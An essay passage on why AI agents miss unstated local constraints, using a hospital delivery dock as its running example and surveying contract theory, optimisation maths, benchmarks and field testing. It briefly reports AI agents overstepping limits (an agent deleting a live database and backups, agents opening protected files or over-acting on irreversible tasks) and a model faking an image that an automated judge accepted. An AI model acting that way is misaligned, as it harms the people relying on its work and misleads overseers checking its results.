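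The hospital could make the check compulsory, as Anthropic did with Claudius's quotes. Its booking system could keep every long-trailer booking provisional until the agent had entered the lodge's answer for that morning, and reject the booking if the tanker was coming. The agent would then not have to suspect a problem or remember to ask, but someone at the hospital would have to know about the tanker to write the rule.

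## Why a specification leaves local constraints out

An agent's specification is everything that tells it what to achieve and what to avoid, including its instructions, objective and limits. The purchasing manager who set up the hospital's agent told it to keep three days' stock and avoid weekend charges, but left a rule about tanker mornings out of the specification. A more careful writer might have included it, but nobody could have listed every constraint.

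The manager left out some constraints because she had never worked on the dock and didn't know about them. Others did not exist yet, such as any limit that would apply if the gas supplier switched to a longer tanker. She left out still others because they seemed too obvious to mention. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter give the example of someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space. The person doesn't mean files for current projects or files with no backup, but is unlikely to say so.

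Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that language models could infer 41.1% of the requirements that a prompt left out, but that incomplete prompts were twice as likely to give worse results when the model or wording changed. Stating every requirement did not reliably help, because requirements can conflict and the models could follow only so many at once. Newer models can probably follow longer lists, but they still have to choose when two requirements conflict.

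### Contracts have the same gaps

People who hire other people have always had this problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to a contract. A complete contract would state what each party must do and will receive in every possible circumstance. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can rarely write one. The parties cannot think of everything, drafting takes time, and a court cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

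Incomplete contracts work because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. One day a vase is in her way, and she walks round it even though her contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad reputation with other employers or feel ashamed. Courts treat some obligations of this kind as implied terms, and custom supplies many more. Both sides know this when they sign, so they can accept an agreement with gaps. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase.

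A language-model agent is better off than that robot. It has what it learned in training about how people behave, its developer's rules, and whatever the hospital tells it, and these take the place of custom and courts. Nobody needs to tell it that a trailer must not crush a porter. But it has no wages or reputation to lose, and it will not remember a driver's angry complaint unless someone stores it where the agent will look.

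Applying shared norms also depends on knowing the facts. The worker can see the vase, but the hospital's agent didn't know about the tanker. A haulier new to the hospital wouldn't know about it either, but he would probably make the mistake only once, because the porters would tell him.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not recommend writing a community's norms into the machine, because norms vary too much with the situation. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, breaking the vase may be right, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI that can consult norms outside its own objective, as the worker does.

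### When only the limits are missing

Recent experiments suggest that a missing limit is harder to notice than a missing goal. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote seven versions of 48 computer tasks. One gave full instructions, and the others made the goal, the context or the limits either vague or absent. They ran five models in four agent programs and checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the limits in the full version:

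| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Kept to the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% |

Agents without a goal left the work unfinished in most runs, which a manager would soon notice. Agents that weren't told the limits finished the task as often as before, but none of the 2,880 runs both finished it and kept to the limits.

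The 4.7% figure makes the agents look more careless than they were. In one task, an agent had to find times for a customer meeting, and the full instructions prohibited opening certain protected files. The version without limits omitted both this ban and the warnings in the file tools' descriptions, and it included the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". Many employees would have opened the files too. When the limits were vague instead of absent, agents kept to them in 46.6% of runs.

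Agents rarely asked about the limits. Huang and colleagues estimate that if every agent that asked a question had received the full instructions, the 4.7% would have risen only to 9.4%.

### What an incomplete objective does over time

A missing limit does no harm if the agent has no reason to cross it. An objective can supply a reason, even if it says nothing about the limit. Designers usually give a system a proxy objective, a measurable goal that it pursues in place of what its users want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically what happens when the proxy omits some of the things people value. Their model makes these assumptions:

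- People care about several features of the world and would like more of each.
- The features compete for limited resources, so once those run out, raising one means lowering another.
- Each feature has a lowest possible level.
- The agent keeps improving its proxy as far as the resources allow, and nobody intervenes.

If the agent settles on its best possible state, every feature missing from the proxy must be at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on a feature in the proxy, and score higher. This happens even if the agent is merely indifferent to the missing features.

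Whether people end up worse off depends on where they started and how low the omitted features can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that values advertising revenue a, good engagement g, varied content v and community well-being w. The total value is a + g + v + w, and the site's limited resources require

a² + g² + v² + w² ≤ 100

The best result is 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. Suppose the agent maximises only a + g, and no feature can fall below zero. It ends with about 7.1 each of a and g and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. A site that started with 1 of each feature still gains a lot, but a site that started near the best result ends up worse off.

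They prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when each further gain is worth less and takes more resources. At the dock, the omitted feature might be the empty half-hours between deliveries. An agent that minimises the cost per pallet has reason to fill them, and filling the first few will probably save money. Once they are all full, one late lorry delays every delivery after it.

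The loss is avoidable in the model. If the agent can hold every omitted feature at its present level, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. A person can also revise the proxy at regular intervals. For this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where U is the value to people, C is the use of resources and sᵢ is the level of feature i. It measures how much people gain from a little more of the feature for the resources it takes. If each new proxy contains the features with the highest sensitivity, the agent wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks, then each round improves matters until the most sensitive features matter about equally. If the agent might waste resources, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch it off immediately.

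The hospital's agent does not fit the model exactly, because it makes a limited number of bookings and has some idea of what people want beyond its instructions. Regular revision also depends on someone knowing which features are getting worse, and a manager who never hears about stuck trailers will not add them to the objective.

### Why a wider search can pick a worse plan

An agent can face a similar problem in a single decision. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased, because the chosen option tends to be one whose estimate was too high. In their example, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate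 averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which in simple cases pull each one towards what is typical for such options. This corrects the expectation, but if all the estimates are equally reliable, the same option still comes first, and it was the right choice anyway. An unrecorded constraint causes a worse problem because the errors are not random and make the plans that break the constraint look better than they are.

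Suppose the hospital's agent generates several delivery plans and chooses the one with the shortest time in the records. One plan in ten breaks an unrecorded constraint and so leads to a wait at the dock. Because the records omit the wait, those plans show times spread evenly over 50 to 90 minutes. The others show times spread evenly over 60 to 100. The chance of choosing a plan that breaks the constraint depends on the fastest time among the n candidates:

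1. If it is under 60 minutes, the plan must break the constraint, because no other kind of plan shows such a time. Each candidate has a chance of 1/10 × 10/40 = 0.025 of being under 60, so the chance that at least one is under 60 is 1 − 0.975ⁿ.
2. If it is between 60 and 90 minutes, the plan breaks the constraint one time in ten, because both kinds of plan are spread evenly over this range. The chance of this case is 0.975ⁿ − 0.225ⁿ.
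3. If it is over 90 minutes, the plan cannot break the constraint. Each candidate has a chance of 9/10 × 10/40 = 0.225 of being over 90, so the chance that all of them are is 0.225ⁿ.

Adding these up gives

P(n) = (1 − 0.975ⁿ) + 0.1 × (0.975ⁿ − 0.225ⁿ)

If the wait is 50 minutes, as it was for the trailer of dialysis fluid, the averages for the chosen plan are:

| Plans compared | Chance of breaking the constraint | Recorded time (minutes) | Real time (minutes) |
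|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 79 | 84 |
| 2 | 14% | 72 | 79 |
| 10 | 30% | 62 | 77 |
| 100 | 93% | 54 | 100 |

The recorded time keeps improving as the agent compares more plans. The real time improves too at first, but with 100 plans it is worse than if the agent had picked one at random.

These results depend on the assumption that the missing wait makes bad plans look ten minutes faster. If both kinds of plan appeared to take from 60 to 100 minutes, the agent would choose a bad one 10% of the time, however many it compared. If the bad plans looked ten minutes slower, an agent comparing ten plans would choose a bad one less than 1% of the time. The assumption is realistic wherever the records include the time needed to respect a constraint, such as a second trip by a short truck, but not the time lost by breaking it.

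Even if only one plan in a hundred were bad, an agent comparing 100 plans would still choose a bad one 23% of the time, and an agent comparing 1,000 would do so 92% of the time. The formula assumes that the plans are independent, but an agent's plans often resemble each other, so 100 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

### Limits and caution

One remedy is to optimise less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on jobs where only some results can be measured. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. The hospital could similarly have its agent compare ten plans instead of 100. In the illustration this saves 23 minutes, but where the records are complete, the hospital only gives up better plans. It also can't work out the best number of plans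 to compare without knowing about the constraint.

A hard limit is a rule that the booking system enforces whatever the agent decides. It works well against known dangers. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms rely on. An agent assigned to work on a test system reportedly deleted the live database and its backups. A lock on the live system would have prevented this, even if whoever set it up had not foreseen the agent's mistake.

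The hospital could ban long trailers from early slots at the dock. If a tanker blocked one early slot in ten, the ban would save an average of £60 per booking in stuck trailers and cost £36 in unnecessary short trucks, using the same costs as in the earlier decision to ask or act. If the tanker blocked only one in 200, the ban would save £3 and cost nearly £40. Somebody would also have to review the ban when the tanker or the dock changed.

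When nobody knows the constraint, an agent can prefer actions that people can undo. A provisional booking, for example, is easy to change until the trailer leaves the depot. But this helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and carriers may charge for holding a slot or cancelling late.

Operators should not count on agents to be more careful with irreversible actions. Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and agent program on 2,208 versions of instructions for maintaining software, such as deleting an old branch of code. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording suggested that a mistake would be contained, and in 64.0% when it suggested a shared system where a mistake could not be undone. Depending on the combination, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs. How clearly the instruction identified its target mattered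 much more. When it named the exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest. The models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, were not the strongest available, and the danger was conveyed only through wording, so newer agents may respond better. Ji and colleagues recommend enforcing limits below the level of the agent in any case.

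An agent that stays close to current practice can avoid violating some constraints that nobody has stated. In the illustration, the hospital could reject any plan faster than its fastest recorded delivery. If the porters had always respected the constraint, no recorded delivery would have taken less than 60 minutes. With this filter, an agent comparing 100 plans would choose a bad one about 10% of the time instead of 93%, and the average real time would fall from 100 minutes to about 65. The filter can't reduce the rate of bad choices below 10%, because most bad plans show ordinary times. It would also reject any real improvement that beat the record.

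### Existing arrangements as evidence

A more ambitious approach is to work out why a place is the way it is. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase in the middle of a busy room is still intact, the people there have probably been walking round it. A robot can infer that they want the vase intact, even if its instructions mention only the door on the far side.

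Their method considers different preferences θ that people might have, and looks for those that make the present state s₀ most likely:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

The sum covers every sequence of past actions that would have ended in s₀. If people didn't care about the vase, many of those sequences would have left it broken.

Shah and colleagues compared this method in small grid worlds with two simpler kinds of caution, a penalty for any change and a penalty for irreversible changes. All three protected the vase in the middle of the room. In another world, a toy train ran round a track. The robot penalized for any change broke the train to keep it in place, while the robot penalized for irreversible changes left it alone. But when the train needed a new battery, the same robot let it run down, because using up a battery is irreversible. The robot that inferred preferences put in the next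 battery, because one was already gone and the train was still running.

The new method failed when the vase stood where the person would never have walked. The vase would have stayed intact there whether or not the person cared about it, so the robot had no evidence of care and broke it. Both simpler robots went around it. The method also needed a full description of how the world worked and a list of the features that might matter. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), reported fairly good results in simulated movement tasks from a few observed states, but found that such observations could not completely replace other information about what people want.

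The hospital's agent could reason in the same way from old bookings. Suppose the porters used long trailers for one delivery in five, but never in the last 30 deliveries that arrived while a tanker was unloading. If the tanker made no difference, the chance of seeing no long trailers in those 30 deliveries would be 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800. With only five such deliveries, the chance would be about one in three, so the pattern would be weak evidence. The bookings must also date from before the agent took over, when the porters were still making the choices. Someone also has to think of checking for tankers, as with the rules that researchers inferred from Amazon's delivery routes.

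Shah and colleagues assume that people have already arranged the world as they want it. The main objection is that people's arrangements also contain their bad habits. A method that treats every regularity as a preference would preserve habits like the Shanghai couriers' tendency to favor the nearest stop. An arrangement may also suit the people who made it at someone else's expense.

The objection is a good reason not to treat current practice as a hard limit, but a long-standing habit may still be worth asking about. The agent can penalize plans that depart from an existing arrangement, as UPS's software did. If the penalty were too low, the agent would break constraints it didn't know about, and if it were too high, the hospital would gain little from having an agent.

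### Leaving the decision at the dock

Another remedy from contract theory is to specify who decides when the contract does not cover a situation. In the economic models that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield review, control should go to the party whose choices outside the contract have the larger effect on the joint result. The porter should probably decide what to do about a trailer that may not fit, while the agent or a manager who can see both sites should probably decide how they share short trucks.

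A person can have the right to make a choice without being able to make it in practice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Aghion and Tirole, who call the right formal authority and the ability real authority. A porter who may reject any booking but never sees the list of bookings has only formal authority.

Making the porters approve every booking would have the same drawback as constant questions. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests, though many of these are presumably harmless. A purchasing manager who has never heard of the tanker can still specify that the porters see the list and may change any delivery to the rear dock.

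## Why tests overstate how an agent will do on site

Before buying the hospital's agent, the purchasing manager could have looked up its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare models. She might have learned how well it handles spreadsheets and booking tools, but almost nothing about how it would do at the dock. Benchmark makers need tasks that any agent can attempt and that someone can mark fairly, so they remove most of what is specific to any one site.

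### How making a test removes local context

A benchmark task consists of an instruction, some materials and a way to grade the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) describes 240 tasks, most of them made from jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. The freelancers supplied the brief, the files and the finished work for each job. The researchers checked that nothing necessary was missing, and went back to the freelancer if something was. This is fair to the agents, but the freelancers already knew what each job had required, so they could include in the brief anything the client had mentioned halfway through.

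The researchers started with 550 projects and dropped those that involved dealing with people. They had already excluded work that needed someone to be there in person or a long wait for the result. In the kinds of work they left out, workers often find out what matters by asking someone or going to look.

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) went through similar filtering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. At least three people reviewed each task, and the writers revised it in response. If a reviewer couldn't follow a task without knowing something about the writer's old office, the writer presumably added the fact or changed the task. The prompts give the full context, and the benchmark leaves out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people.

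Grading further limits what a test can cover, because the right answer has to follow from the files. The hidden-fact questions by Gruenbaum and colleagues cover only facts that have left evidence in the records. Their program also drops any question that fails its checks, for example because a customer has two contracts and the question could refer to either. An agent could answer every question correctly and be no better at discovering something that porters only ever say aloud.

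Turning the morning of the tanker into a benchmark task would remove most of its difficulty. The task's writer knows about the oxygen, so he would state the rule or leave a clue to it in the gate log. If reviewers disagreed about whether a skilled driver could have squeezed past the cordon, he would make the gap a metre narrower. To include the tanker driver's phone call, he would have to add a transcript, which the real hospital doesn't have.

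Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with less help, cutting the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. They removed details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the context. But it still had the files, so the experiment is closer to a test of how well an agent finds recorded information than of how it copes when nobody has recorded a fact. GPT-5 is also more than a year old.

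### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Agents score far higher on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index, and it is tempting to put this down to the second benchmark being closer to real work:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 240, from 23 categories of freelance work |
| Origin | Written by professionals for the test | Mostly past freelance jobs |
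| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical result | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Standard | As good as a professional's work | As good as a professional's work, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best score at launch, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Latest score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

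GPT-5.5 set a GDPval record in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The 84.9% figure comes from an automated news summary, *OpenAI GPT-5.5 GA + agentic coding/math SOTA crushing Claude 4.7*. The 15.8% figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported it as 16.1% in July.

Missing context cannot explain the difference between the two benchmarks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that both give the agent all the information it needs. A more likely explanation is that AI is worse at producing video and 3D models than text. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, early agents failed mainly because of poor quality, incomplete work, faulty files and inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. An agent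 could have failed in all these ways even if it had known everything about the client.

The way researchers ran the agents mattered too. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents on the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By the time Fable 5 took the test, the Center for AI Safety was allowing up to 24 hours, had installed more than 30 professional programs and had added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Some of the rise from 4% to 15.8% may therefore come from these changes. Task length is a weaker explanation because the evidence is mixed. Models did worse on longer tasks on GDPval, but their success rate on the Remote Labor Index did not fall on projects that took people longer.

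Brand and Burnham also describe APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks that hides the relevant files among duplicates and unrelated projects. The best agent scored 30% on it in February. The clutter makes the test more like office work than a tidy folder would, but the instructions still contain everything the agent needs to understand the task.

For newer models, the available GDPval results are mostly relative. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 1,866 points on GDPval's public tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a fixed score of 1,600. On the usual scale for such ratings, Opus 5.5 would beat it in

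1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−266/400)) ≈ 82%

of comparisons. The scale includes no professionals, so a manager cannot use it to decide whether an agent is good enough to replace one.

Even a high score on the right tasks says little about time saved, because somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time per task, if a professional tries the model once and redoes the job when the result is not good enough, as

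M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is the share of tasks on which its work beats a professional's, and H is the time a professional needs to do the task. For GPT-5, the figures were about 4.5 minutes, 109 minutes, 39% and 404 minutes, which gives 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional, but using it this way would have made the professional only 1.12 times as fast.

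### Software, where the gap is easiest to measure

Software projects have both automatic tests and maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, so researchers can compare benchmark results with the judgment of people on site. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems from open-source projects. Epoch AI explains that a model receives the problem's description and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes a change. One set of tests checks that the change fixes the problem, and another checks that it hasn't broken anything else.

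For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by people, without telling them who had written each one. The projects had accepted all 47 human changes years before, but this time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for such inconsistency, METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests alone. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have got into the project.

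Maintainers rejected some changes for reasons specific to the project, such as ignoring its standards, but other changes were wrong by any standard because they left the original bug in place, which the tests had missed. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets feedback and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

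Automatic tests can also be unfair to agents. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that project tests are sometimes too strict, because they were written to check one particular change and may reject a different but valid solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found an acceptable change for only one problem.

In an earlier randomised trial, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on their own open-source projects in early 2025, with AI allowed on about half of the tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. One likely cause of the slowdown, according to METR, was that the AI tools lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of their projects.

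That result is now out of date. In February 2026, METR reported that developers who returned for a second trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the new data unreliable and thought they probably understated the time AI saves, because many developers had declined to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

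In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared AI users with similar non-users among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The latest tools, which work largely on their own, brought the total increase in coding activity to 180%. But MIT Sloan's summary of the study puts the increase at 50% for projects and 30% for releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total use did not rise.

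Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the parts of the job that people still do, and estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a standard economic formula with that elasticity, and with equal weight on both, output is

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's contribution and H is the people's, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. If A became infinite, output would still rise by only 26%.

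The study did not measure local knowledge, and people may be slow to release software because they are reviewing it, deciding what customers want or waiting for a manager. But a hospital that judged its agent by the number of bookings would make the same mistake as a firm that counted lines of code.

### Testing the agent at the dock

The hospital can find out more from a test of its own, in four steps:

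1. Collect near misses, meaning plans that would have failed if nobody had changed them. Porters are more likely to remember these if the manager asks "Which deliveries did you change last month?" than if she asks for the dock's rules. For each one, she notes what the porter changed, how he knew, and whether any record showed the problem at the time. Drivers and ward nurses will remember others.
2. Replay past cases. The agent gets only the records that existed when the porter made the booking. She mixes in ordinary mornings, because otherwise an agent that always booked short trucks would pass, and keeps some of the near misses from whoever writes the agent's instructions.
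3. Run the agent silently. It plans each day's real deliveries, but the porters go on making the bookings and nobody acts on the agent's plans. Afterwards, a porter marks the plans that would have failed.
4. Release it in stages, starting with paper towels and short trucks, then long trailers, and dialysis fluid last. The hospital decides beforehand how many failures would send it back a stage.

In a replay, an agent can have information that wasn't available at the time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks treat a past period as if it were still to come, such as a request to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025. An agent that can look up what happened may find these tasks easier. At the dock, an agent could learn about the tanker from a gate log that runs past the morning in question.

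The Center for AI Safety's experience suggests that having a second model mark the silent plans would be cheaper but risky. Its researchers built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with people about earlier agents, 3.3% of whose projects people had accepted. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. GPT-5.5 once used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, though anyone who opened the 3D model could see that it was malformed. The judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so a hospital might use one to compare two agents. But a judge that reads only the dock calendar will approve the 7.30 trailer, because it has no more information than the agent that booked it.

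Three measures are enough to begin with. The first is the number of constraint violations per hundred jobs,

100 × V ÷ J

where V is the number of plans that break a local constraint and J is the number of jobs. A plan counts even if a porter catches it in time, since otherwise good porters would make a bad agent look safe. The hospital should also record how much harm each violation would have done.

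A question is useful if its answer changes the agent's plan. The hospital needs to know how many useful questions the agent asks per hundred jobs, and what share of all its questions are useful. During the silent run, a porter can answer the questions after making his own booking, and the manager can compare the agent's plans before and after each answer.

The measure for overrides is the share that later evidence proves right, for example when a gate log shows that the tanker came. It shows how often a porter's reasons hold up, but not whether he knew anything that wasn't in the records.

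Reviewers will miss some violations, and two people working separately can estimate how many. If a porter finds eight, a driver finds six, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is

8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

They have found ten between them, so about two remain. The estimate will be too low if some violations are hard for anyone to spot.

### How many silent runs are enough

Suppose the agent breaks a constraint once in 200 jobs. If each job is independent of the others, the chance of seeing at least one violation in n silent runs is

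1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

After 100 runs, the chance is only 39%. To reach higher chances, the hospital needs:

| Chance of seeing at least one violation | Silent runs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 139 |
| 90% | 460 |
| 95% | 598 |
| 99% | 919 |

If the hospital completes 598 runs without a violation, it can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is at most 0.5 per hundred jobs.

At forty bookings a day, 598 runs would take 15 days, which is too short because violations at the dock are not independent. If a tanker comes on one morning in ten and spoils two bookings each time, the average is still one booking in 200, but both violations fall on the same day. The chance that no tanker comes in 15 days is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. The silent run has to last 29 days and cover 1,160 bookings to have a 95% chance of including a tanker morning. This calculation treats deliveries as random, but gas deliveries are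 more regular than that, so a somewhat shorter run might be enough for the tanker. The hospital would have to wait for winter or rely on the porters' near misses for a constraint that applies only when the road ices over.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every violation. If he notices only half, the hospital needs 1,197 independent runs instead of 598. Showing that the agent is better than the porters takes far more data. The hospital would need roughly 4,700 jobs from each to reliably distinguish a violation rate of one in 200 from one in 100.

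Even a long silent run cannot show what work will stop when the agent takes over. The porters are still making the bookings, so they still take the tanker driver's call and remind the carrier's clerk about long trailers. Only the staged release tests how the dock runs without that work, which is a good reason to keep each stage going for several mornings when a tanker comes.

### What the test costs and where it applies

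If a porter takes two minutes to check a plan, checking 1,160 plans takes about 39 hours and costs about £770 at £20 an hour. An agent that causes one stuck trailer in every 200 bookings costs this hospital about £120 a day, at £600 a trailer, so if the test leads to a fix, it pays for itself in about a week. A clinic with two deliveries a day would need well over a year to collect as many bookings, so it might do better to rely on replays and have somebody check every plan. Reviewing only the long trailers would save the hospital time, but it would find only the kind of problem the hospital already suspected.

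A good result at one hospital is weak evidence about the next, because the next may have no oxygen tanker but share its yard with a school. METR's three software projects are a small example of how findings only partly carry over. Maintainers were stricter than the tests in all three, but the effect of newer models differed. The gap between tests and maintainers widened on Sphinx, a program for writing documentation, and seemed to narrow on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, though that estimate is very noisy.

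For a supplier that sells the agent to many hospitals, the number of sites matters more than the number of bookings. If it tests the agent at ten randomly chosen hospitals and finds no serious problem at any of them, the share of hospitals with such a problem could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

at 95% confidence, even if each test covered a million bookings.

The supplier can reuse the procedure and the list of near misses. A manager at the second hospital who reads about the tanker may think to ask what else uses the turning space. The replays are easy to repeat, so the first hospital can run them again whenever the supplier changes the model. When the gas company changes its tanker, the answers in the old replays will be wrong, and the porters will have to supply new ones.

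## How workers' corrections reach the agent, and why they may not

When a porter swaps a long trailer for a short truck, he fixes one delivery. The agent will book a long trailer again on the next tanker morning unless his correction changes what it does. For that to happen, somebody has to notice the bad plan, correct it, record the correction with a reason, and turn it into a stored rule. The agent then has to find and use the rule, and somebody has to withdraw it when it stops being true. This path from a correction to the agent's later behaviour is a feedback loop.

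A loop with this many steps can fail even if each step is fairly reliable. If each of the six steps before withdrawal works nine times in ten, the correction gets through with a probability of

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

If a porter makes the same correction on three tanker mornings, the chance that it reaches the agent at least once rises to about 90%. This assumes that failures are random and independent. If the booking form has no field for entering a reason, the correction will fail to reach the agent every time.

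### Fixes that leave no trace

The quickest way to fix the booking is to ring the carrier, but the booking system then still shows a 13.6-metre trailer at 7.30. The driver of the short truck reports that he delivered on time, so the log shows the original plan as successful even though it wasn't carried out.

The more problems the porters fix without logging them, the less the agent learns. Suppose it makes 100 early bookings for long trailers, and a tanker would block ten of them. If the porters fix nine, the log shows one failure, and an agent that learns from the log will put the risk at 1% instead of 10%. If a stuck trailer costs £600, the agent expects to lose £6 on each booking instead of the true figure of £60. That is barely more than the £5 it costs to ring the lodge. If the porters fix all ten, the log shows no failures, and the agent sees no reason to ring.

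Porters have little reason to report these fixes. The call to the carrier takes a minute, and filling in a form afterwards doesn't help anyone with that morning's work. But the hospital can find many unreported fixes without a form. If the booking lists a 13.6-metre trailer and the gate log shows a small truck, somebody changed the plan, and a supervisor can ask why on the same day. This check would miss a porter who persuaded the tanker driver to wait ten minutes while the trailer backed in.

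### From one correction to a rule

An entry that says only "short truck, Tuesday, 7.30" fits several rules. It could mean no long trailers on Tuesdays, none before eight, none from that carrier, or none carrying dialysis fluid. "The tanker's hose blocks the turn" leaves far less room for error. (Whether an override deserves to become a rule at all depends on whether it carries knowledge, and this one does.)

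Even when a correction comes with a good reason, someone has to decide how widely the rule applies. Banning long trailers from the rear dock would waste £40 every time the hospital booked a short truck it didn't need, while a note about one Tuesday in March wouldn't help with later deliveries.

Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested how much the form of a stored rule matters, using purchase requests at an invented company. They wrote nine company documents, five of them about purchasing, with 11 rules among them. The agent had to create each purchase correctly or refuse it. Each model handled ten requests four times with each kind of help:

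| What the agent could use | GPT-4.1 correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| No company rules | 30% | 30% |
| Passages found by a search of the documents | 70% | 80% |
| Single rules, stored with the conditions for using them | 88% | 95% |

The search missed rules that apply to everything. An employee asked for notebooks without naming a cost centre, and the agent placed the order even though the company required one for every purchase. The search missed this rule because it was in a finance policy, which does not resemble a request for notebooks. A booking for dialysis fluid doesn't resemble a note about oxygen either, so the hospital should file the tanker rule under "rear dock" and "long vehicles".

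Most of the remaining errors came from a rule that was too broad. Software had extracted it from a document and got its conditions wrong, so the agent sometimes refused purchases that the company allowed. The test was small, used models from 2025, and took its rules from written policies. It shows that agents can use a well-stored rule, but it didn't test whether software can derive one from a porter's correction.

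### Right at one hospital, wrong at the next

Suppose the agent also books deliveries for a second hospital in the same group. A porter at the first has recorded that long trailers should go round to the front while a tanker is unloading, but ambulances arrive at the front of the second hospital. The porter didn't name his hospital in the rule because everyone he works with is there.

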